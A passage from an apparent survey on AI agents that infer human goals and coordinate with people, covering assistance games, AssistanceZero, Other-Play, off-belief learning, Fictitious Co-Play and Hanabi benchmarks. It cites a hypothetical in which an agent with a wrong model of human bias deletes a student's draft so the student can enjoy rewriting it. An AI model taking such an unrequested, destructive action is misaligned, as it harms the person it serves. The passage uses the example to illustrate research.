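Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and errors. The observed policy is π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward. Even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward from that knowledge alone.

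It seems natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person values nothing, and the planner always returns π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
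- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Given a program for the true planner and reward, a little extra code can run the planner to obtain π and then build any of these explanations from it. In a reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish the true explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

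Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They don't prove this, but even if they are wrong, simplicity doesn't single out the true explanation.

A clone avoids the problem because it copies only the policy, which is the same under all these explanations. But if the cook burns the soup by mistake, the clone burns it too. An agent that tries to do what the cook wants needs some assumption about which actions are mistakes. People routinely make such judgements about each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

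### Assuming or learning how people go wrong

The maximum-entropy model assumes that worse choices are less likely, while the Boltzmann policy distribution also treats mistakes as lasting habits. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of how the wrong assumption can mislead an agent. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If the agent assumes that the student puts too much weight on short-term pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

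Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data, using a neural network as the planner and training it on the behaviour of simulated people. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the reward in some of the tasks. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that agents will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

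If the agent has the right model of a person's mistakes, it can use them to infer how strongly the person prefers one option to another. A person who always takes the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who chooses the better option 73% of the time values it about 1 point more than the other, while one who chooses it 95% of the time values it about 3 points more.

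In a driving example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like going fast, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. Short-sighted drivers do reveal it, because those who like speed begin to overtake.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of them, at some strength, the simulated person revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational person did, given enough data and an agent with an exact model of the irrationality. But an agent that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random noise. Inferring goals therefore also depends on an accurate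 model of human behaviour, and the recordings used to train a clone could help a designer build such a model.

### Helping with a goal only the person knows

A robot that has learned that somebody wants coffee should fetch some for that person, not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into the definition of an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the situation, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ, which it updates by watching what the human does.

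Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. The robot's best action often differs from what the human would do. If the human is carrying a bowl to the table, for example, the robot can bring the spoons. The robot may also have different abilities, which may make it impossible to copy the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate both points with a game in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

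Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes the human is working as if alone, it infers that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1, and the robot infers that the human values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Under the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

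People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them, and an agent that assumes they are only trying to do the task efficiently will miss some of what they are trying to teach. In a simulated navigation task, a robot estimated the reward more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach it than from demonstrations that simply scored as many points as possible.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which such teaching can resolve all the robot's uncertainty in a single step. Standard inference is limited in these games because some actions serve different tasks equally well and so don't reveal which task the person has in mind. If the person chooses among those actions to inform the robot, and the robot interprets the choice that way, the choice can identify the goal. The paper demonstrates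 this in a simple block-building task. The method depends on the human and the robot reasoning about each other in compatible ways, which a robot can't assume with a stranger.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas early assistance games had only a handful. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the AI assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change.

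Placing a block that has probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 points on average, so in the short run it raises the expected score only when p is above one half. At the start of training, most of an assistant's placements are wrong, so assistants trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero deals with this by learning to predict separately from learning to act. Its network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the score still to come. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, and the network learns from the actions the search selects. In a test with a simulated builder, a version without memory of earlier steps placed no useful blocks overall, while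 the full version built about a quarter of the house.

Training needed a simulated builder, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They compared several models with real people building alone:

| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
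| Clone with piKL-style search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reinforcement learning model built much too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because its errors accumulated. Adding search brought the speed close to real people's with little loss of accuracy, so Laidlaw and colleagues used this model as the builder when training the final assistant, which doesn't itself play like a builder.

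They compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, using 10,000 games played by a clone, and acted when it was confident. The other started from that model and learned to copy an expert human assistant. Tests with the simulated builder gave these averages:

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
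|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the agent that copied the expert assistant, and with a human expert, in varying order. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extended 0.3 to 0.5 on either side, so the three ratings are clearly distinct. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, when someone broke one or two blocks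 of a wall that it had built too high, it removed others itself.

The two imitating assistants probably failed for different reasons. One learned from builders who could see the blueprint, but it couldn't, so it lacked the information that determined their actions. More recordings would teach it what houses usually look like, but not which house a particular person wants. The other learned from an expert assistant who couldn't see the blueprint either, so it could in principle copy the expert's behaviour exactly. A perfect copy would have been as helpful as the expert, who was more helpful than AssistanceZero, but the agent had only nine sessions to learn from. The experiment is strong evidence that, given a simulator and a collection of example houses, inferring goals makes better use of a few recordings than copying does. It doesn't show that copying a good helper would fail with enough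 data.

### What a goal leaves open

Inferring goals is most useful when the agent doesn't know what the person is trying to do. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, the rules already define the score. A player may still privately prefer something, such as making tomato soup in Overcooked, but the main difficulty in these games is coordinating on a shared aim.

Knowing a partner's goal doesn't tell an agent which convention the partner uses. Two Hanabi players can both want 25 points and still read the same hint differently. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the optimal pair of policies is the best that a human and a robot could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned the goal. When several pairs are equally good, the human and robot still have to settle on one, a problem the researchers acknowledge but leave for future work. Recordings of human play can show which convention people use.

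An agent could try to learn conventions as part of the reward, but it might then mistake a convention for a preference. For example, an agent that infers a British driver's reward from recordings made in Britain may conclude that the driver values being on the left. That reward predicts the driver's behaviour well at home, but in France it would lead the agent into oncoming traffic. The driver actually wants to be on the same side as everyone else, but recordings from a country where everyone keeps left are consistent with both preferences.

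## Training good partners without human data

Some researchers think AI agents can learn in simulation to work with people they have no data on. On this view, a good partner has to cope with whatever the other player does, but it doesn't need to resemble a person. Similarly, a removal worker who has worked with many colleagues on many staircases can carry a sofa downstairs with a stranger, without any records of how that stranger moves furniture.

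The methods below don't train on recordings of people doing the task. Some rule out conventions that a stranger couldn't guess, while others make the agent practise with many partners or in many places.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues designed a training method called *Other-Play* for the problem in their lever game. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of a game's situations and actions that leaves every score unchanged, such as swapping two levers that are both worth 1 point. In Other-Play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, but each practice game applies a randomly chosen symmetry φ to the copy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

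E[J(π, φ(π))],

the average score over all the relabellings.

In the version with nine 1-point levers and one worth 0.9, an agent that always pulls a particular 1-point lever matches its relabelled copy only one time in nine, because the copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Relabelling never swaps the 0.9-point lever with another, so an agent that always pulls it always matches its copy and earns 0.9. Mixing the two choices doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the 0.9-point lever with probability p, and one of the others the rest of the time, earns 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9 on average, which is highest when p = 1.

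In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. A private code that gives "red" and "blue" different meanings stops working when the partner's colours are shuffled. Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32 points. Agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable scored 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

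Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but no one played the same deck twice. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, each with a standard error of about 1.2. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = .004).

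The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training. An agent that plays well with separately trained agents of the same design therefore won't necessarily play well with people.

Shuffling the colours also leaves some private codes intact. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works however the colours are arranged, but a person would have no reason to guess it.

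### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) blocks such codes by changing how the agent interprets its partner. At every turn, the agent assumes that a fixed policy π₀ chose all past actions, but everyone will play the new policy π₁ from now on. In the simplest version, π₀ acts at random. If a random player names "green", the partner learns which cards are green, but can't infer anything from the decision to name that colour.

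A small game shows the effect. Alice can see whether a pet hidden from Bob is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and collect 0.5 points.

If Bob treats Alice's past actions as random, he learns nothing from the light. A guess is worth zero on average, so he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, he guesses correctly and the pair gets 10 − 5 = 5, so removing it is her best choice. Self-play agents instead learned to use the light as a code. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 points and the rest lost 10. Off-belief agents earned 5 points with every off-belief partner.

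In principle, every training run reaches the same policy. On the last turn, the beliefs implied by π₀ determine what each action is worth. Those values determine the best policy for the turn before, and so on back to the start. If several actions are equally good, the agent gives them equal probability. This only holds if players take turns. When two drivers swerve at the same moment, there are no past actions to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Putting the moves in an artificial order solves this, but the resulting policy can depend on the order chosen.

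Taking every action at face value wastes information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process with π₁ as the new π₀. The level 2 agent assumes that its partner gave hints as a sensible level 1 player would, the level 3 agent builds on level 2, and so on. These are the average Hanabi scores:

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
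| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

An agent with no conventions can thus score nearly 21 out of 25. Reasoning about what a sensible partner would have meant adds about 3 points, and agents from separate training runs can still coordinate with each other. Level 4 also scored higher than level 1 when paired with a clone of human players (16.76 versus 13.56). Hu and colleagues point out that people can invent a convention partway through a game, which their method doesn't capture.

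### Capture the Flag and individual skill

A designer can make the agent practise with partners that have different conventions, instead of ruling conventions out. An early success came in Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents on randomly generated maps, drawing each agent's teammates and opponents from that population.

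Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in randomly mixed teams, without knowing which players were agents. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. DeepMind (2019) reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

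The agents were also much better individual players. They succeeded in 80% of their attempts to tag an opponent, compared with 48% for people, and they responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did. Better aim therefore doesn't fully explain their wins, but navigating and choosing when to attack are individual skills too.

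The skill ratings can't separate individual ability from teamwork, because they assume that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If d is the difference between two teams' totals, the stronger team wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If people are rated 1000 and an agent 1400, the formula gives a person and an agent a 91% chance of beating two people, whether the agent helps its teammate or ignores them. A better test of compatibility would be whether mixed teams do better or worse than the sum of their members' ratings predicts. The survey is more direct evidence of cooperation, although people may call a teammate collaborative because the team wins. Individual skill probably explains much of the agents' success, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

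### Fictitious Co-Play

Overcooked has no opponents to outshoot. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, used it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) to test a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting points, so that different agents settle on different conventions. They save each agent at three stages: before training, when it scores half as much as it eventually will, and at the end. This produces 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. The partners then stop learning, and a new agent trains to maximise its average score with all of them,

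(1/96) Σ J(π, ρᵢ).

Since the partners are fixed, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

Practice with less skilled partners was essential. The full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. When the same two versions were tested with untrained partners, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised the score with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, and going up to 128 added almost nothing. Strouse and colleagues chose 32 after these tests, so human data had some influence on the design even though the agent never trained on it.

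The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens that Carroll and colleagues had used, with a random sequence of partners. Participants earned 10 cents for every soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained as a best response to a human clone (t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001). They also outscored teams with a self-play agent and teams with an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, but the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047), which is weak evidence on its own, especially as one of several comparisons. In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts,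 people sometimes preferred another agent.

The agent also used pots more like people did, without having copied anyone. In kitchens with two pots, people and this agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it and people blocked each other less. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

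Part of the higher score may come from the agent's ability to work alone. Practising with untrained partners teaches an agent to do most of the cooking itself, and people in the study spent little of their time moving. But the agent still scored at least as well as the others in the Forced Coordination layout, where neither player can work alone, so this ability can't explain all of its advantage.

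The study is strong evidence that an agent can become compatible with people without learning from recordings of them, but much weaker evidence that human data is useless. This is because one agent practised with 96 partners and the other with a single clone of human play, which had learned from less data than Carroll and colleagues used. The best agent in the later GAMMA experiments combined varied partners with data from human games, as Strouse and colleagues had suggested. In that team's study, people also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the 32-agent population (p = .003), though the two agents' scores didn't differ significantly.

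### Practising in many places

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for new partners, but only in kitchens it has trained in. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training across many layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained an agent only with copies of itself, but kept changing the layout.

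Jha and colleagues use a game to explain why training in different kitchens helps an agent work with new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different goal squares. If the layout never changes, an agent trained by self-play can learn "I go up and you go down", which fails with a partner who has learned the reverse. When the starting positions and goals vary, the agent needs a rule that works in every layout, such as heading for the goal that its partner isn't approaching.

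An agent trained this way reached a normalised score of 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, where a player that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. On the original layout, Fictitious Co-Play handled new partners better than self-play did, but it failed when the squares moved.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents both scored zero. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

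Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across environments had never trained in either kitchen, while the main versions of its rivals had trained in the one where they were tested. It still outscored Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), but scored lower than E3T. People rated it higher than the rival methods and bumped into it less often than into any other agent. They also rated a version with extra self-play in the test kitchen higher than E3T (p < .01).

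Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent made fewer deliveries because it was so ready to get out of the way. If it adapts to a person with a poor plan, the pair carries out that plan. An agent that people like working with may therefore not achieve the most with them.

### Combining and replacing these kinds of variety

Varying the layout during training doesn't eliminate conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had trained separately across many kitchens. When the agents stood in the same spot below a pot in Counter Circuit, each holding an onion, some tended to go left and others up.

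The *Cross-Environment Co-Play* method varies both partners and layouts. It trains a population of self-play agents across many layouts and saves copies of them at early, middle and late stages. It then trains a new agent with these saved copies, again across many layouts. The new agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a foraging game with an unfamiliar partner and layout, it scored about twice as much as an agent that had trained across many layouts but only with copies of itself.

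In a study with 73 people, the combined method scored higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play and training across environments alone. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the two test kitchens. The study didn't include E3T or an agent trained on human data, so it doesn't show whether adding human games would improve the result.

Not every task has a program that can generate new layouts. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied partners by penalising them for getting close to certain situations, such as standing on a particular square. A partner that has to avoid the shortest route learns another way to do the task. The final agent trains with these partners without any information about what they are avoiding. Blocking the only plate dispenser would make a partner useless,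 so the method gradually blocks a situation less often if blocking it greatly reduces the partner's expected score.

Kang and colleagues tested state blocking with four agents that have to spread out over four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and self-play agents from different runs often settle on different ones. State blocking scored 957 with partners from other runs, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play, although both scored more than 980 with their own copies. They also report strong results with people in Overcooked.

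Most of these games let the agent see its partner at all times. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent networks that estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. In a ring-shaped layout, this agent averaged 126 points with new simulated partners, compared with 77 for the best alternative.

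A fully trained simulated partner can still react faster and more precisely than any person, and a half-trained one makes mistakes that people wouldn't. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give simulated partners human limits. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Each simulated partner takes about 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to act, then waits 120 to 150 before starting another action. It also misses small changes in speed or tilt. Simmons and colleagues took these limits from published research on human perception and movement, and varied them across 45 partners.

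Early results suggest that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. Agents that trained with them matched the strongest alternatives when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, but the researchers had not yet run their planned study with people. The approach doesn't require recording anyone at the task, because human reaction times vary within a fairly narrow range and measurements from one task are useful in another.

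### What the rules can't settle

Measurements of human reaction times don't reveal conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on. The rules of the task don't either, because swapping left and right leaves every score unchanged. With n interchangeable conventions, a method that knows only the rules has a 1/n chance of choosing the one people use. A human language contains far more such choices, and practice without human data, however long, won't reveal what "bread" means.

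Hu and colleagues use the same fact to prove that Other-Play is the best rule for designers who must build their agents separately and whose games have no shared labels. People, however, do have shared labels. The researchers mention a well-known puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and have to decide where to meet. They can succeed because some places are better known than others, a fact that isn't part of the rules.

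The objection matters less when an agent can learn a convention as it plays. In the example with ten two-way conventions, an agent with no human data will guess wrong only about five times in total if each convention comes up repeatedly and the agent can see and remember what its partner does. Those mistakes would cause a few bumps in a kitchen, but on a road the first one could be fatal.

An agent can also sometimes avoid relying on a convention, as Alice does when she removes the barrier. The pair then earns 5 points instead of the 10 it would earn with a shared code. In Hanabi, taking every hint at face value loses about 3 points out of 24. The loss would be much greater in conversation. A traveller who speaks no French can point at a loaf of bread but can't ask why the train is late.

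When a convention is essential and mistakes have serious consequences, the agent needs some information from people, though Lerer and Peysakhovich's results in a traffic game suggest that a little may be enough.

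## Does playing like a person make a better partner?

A clean test would compare agents that are equally good at a game but differ in how human-like they are, and measure how well each one does with real people. The test has to hold skill fixed because most ways of making an agent more or less human-like also change how well it plays. For example, adding search to a clone removes blunders. If the new agent then does better with people, the reason could be that it kept their conventions or that it makes fewer mistakes.

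In some games, it isn't clear what holding skill fixed would mean. In Hanabi, for example, much of the skill is in giving hints that the partner will understand. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played with hand-written agents, chosen at random for each game. Two of these agents, Intentional and Outer, played almost only cards they knew to be safe, but only Intentional considered how the person would respond to a hint. People averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer, counting a game lost to a third mistake as zero. People tend to choose hints for their effect, but doing so is also good Hanabi strategy, so the higher score can't be credited only to Intentional playing like a person.

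### How piKL3 works

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes piKL3, a Hanabi agent that uses human data at three stages. The data came from about 240,000 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena, including every game from a certain period regardless of how well people played. The recorded players averaged 15.88 points. A model trained to imitate them predicted 63.6% of the moves in unseen games and averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. It scored higher than the recorded players partly because it always made the most likely move, which leaves out their occasional odd choices.

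The first stage produces a better model of people, especially strong ones. Two simulated players choose moves with the piKL rule, which weighs a move's expected score against its probability under the clone. To estimate the score, a player guesses many hands it might be holding and plays out the rest of the game from each. The regularisation weight λ varies around 1, 2, 5 or 10, so that some players stay close to the clone (at high λ) and others play better (at low λ). Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a new network to imitate the players. The network takes λ as an input, so it can imitate players of different strengths. Playing with a copy of itself, it averaged 21.81 points at the highest λ and 22.66 at the lowest.

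The second stage trains a best response to this model by reinforcement learning, but the agent picks the move that maximises

Q(a) + λ log τ(a),

where Q(a) is the expected score, τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. If the clone gives one move a hundredth of the probability of another, the agent chooses the rarer move only when it expects to gain at least 0.46 points. The penalty is meant to stop it from learning strange moves that happen to draw a good reply from the model and would confuse a person.

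In the third stage, the agent searches during play, with the best response as its anchor and λ set to 2. The same hundredfold difference in probability now takes 9.2 points to overcome, so the search usually keeps the trained policy's move. It overrides the policy when a move looks disastrous, which can happen if a person creates a situation that never arose in training.

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an agent trained, without a penalty or search, as a best response to the original clone. This agent averaged 23.19 points with the clone, about as many as the second-stage agent scored with its much stronger partner. They suspect the agent had learned to exploit the clone's faults.

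### Hanabi with strangers and with experts

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with the plain best response, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat or arrange conventions in advance, and a third mistake reduced the score to zero. The organisers used random usernames to hide who was who, and both agents paused for longer over difficult moves so that their timing wouldn't reveal that they were AIs.

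| Participants (self-rated) | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The human experts had the lowest overall average. The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so piKL3's lead over the experts is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the averages as independent. The experts may not be worse partners than the agents, but nothing in the table suggests that being human made them better partners for most participants.

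Experts did clearly better with each other, averaging 23.14 (standard error 0.6), which is 6 points more than expert participants scored with the plain best response. Hu and colleagues point out that serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they can quickly recognise in each other. Beginners don't know those conventions. The agents had learned from a website whose players vary widely in skill, and that may have suited beginners better than an expert's habits did. Playing like a person therefore helps when that person is the partner, or at least plays as the partner does.

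The difference between the two agents in this experiment is well within the margin of error. To compare them more precisely, Hu and colleagues recruited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the agents. This time the experts knew which agent they were playing with, and they earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 21.21 points over 111 games with the plain best response and 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 (p = 0.097). They achieved the maximum score in 22.5% of games with the plain best response and 31.9% of games with piKL3 (p = 0.058).

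Those p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.19 and 0.11. The results lean towards piKL3, but chance could produce them fairly often even if the plain best response were equally good.

Even a clear win for piKL3 wouldn't have shown that playing like a person made it a better partner. piKL3 had a stronger model of people to train with, a penalty for unusual moves, and search to catch blunders, and only the penalty was specifically meant to make it play like a person. Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the parts separately. Both agents had also learned from human data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an agent trained without human data would have scored.

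### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Finding people to play hundreds of games is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues created the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a benchmark with artificial partners called human proxies. To make the proxies, they started with clones of players on the website hanab.live, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. Each clone then practised in self-play with a KL penalty for departing from its original policy.

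The practice almost eliminated collapses. In the two-player game, the share of zero scores in self-play fell from 11% and 18% to at most 0.1%, and in the three-player game it fell from 76% and 66% to well under 1%. The two-player proxies still predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, a few percentage points less than the clones did.

Entrants to the challenge may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The organisers keep the rest of the data private, along with the proxies, which run on their server. Each entrant registers an experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. Entrants can also have their agent predict people's moves in unseen games. In the table below, a lower prediction loss means better prediction.

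| Agent | Two players: score | Two players: prediction loss | Three players: score | Three players: prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
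| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 | – | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | – | 14.38 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, chose each move from a written description of the game. Giving it the website's conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, though more than half of those games still ended with zero points. It played only 100 games in each version because of the cost.

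The best two-player agent, trained by off-belief learning, used no human data. The agents that did use human data had very little of it, so this result doesn't show that such data is useless. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone of the entire private data set. It averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, which averaged 22.76 with each other. With enough data, an agent can therefore partner these proxies practically as well as they partner each other while playing much less like a person (its prediction loss was 5.00, and theirs was 0.54). The gap in score was larger in the three-player game, where the best response scored 18.80 and the proxies scored 20.86.

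### Changing only the pull towards human play

Dizdarević and colleagues came closer to a clean test when they checked their own method. They trained a new clone, which averaged 19.53 points when paired with a copy of itself. Starting from this clone, they then trained eight agents that differed only in how heavily they were penalised for playing differently from it. The weight λ is the penalty's share of the training objective, from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with those in piKL.

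| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games in self-play | Zero-score games in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

All eight agents outscored the clone in self-play, with the best averaging 23.42. Most also scored higher with the clone as a partner than two copies of the clone did together. The exceptions were the agents with weights of 0 and 0.01, whose pairs with the clone scored substantially lower. The agent with a weight of 0.70 coordinated well with the clone, even though it was one of the weakest in self-play. A loss of shared conventions can explain this pattern, but differences in skill can't.

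A three-player example shows the same thing more starkly. Both agents did poorly in self-play: a clone averaged 7.19 points, and an agent trained from it without a penalty averaged 3.99. When each agent played with two proxies, the clone's team scored 18.92 and the other agent's team scored 6.93. The clone had kept the proxies' conventions, so it needed only steadier partners to score well.

This is good evidence that training without a penalty destroys conventions an agent learned from people. It also suggests that a moderate penalty is enough, since raising its weight above 0.20 made the agents slightly better at predicting people but brought back the collapses. The limitation is that the clone was both the standard for human-like play and the partner in the main test, which gave an advantage to agents held close to it.

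### Proxies are imitators too

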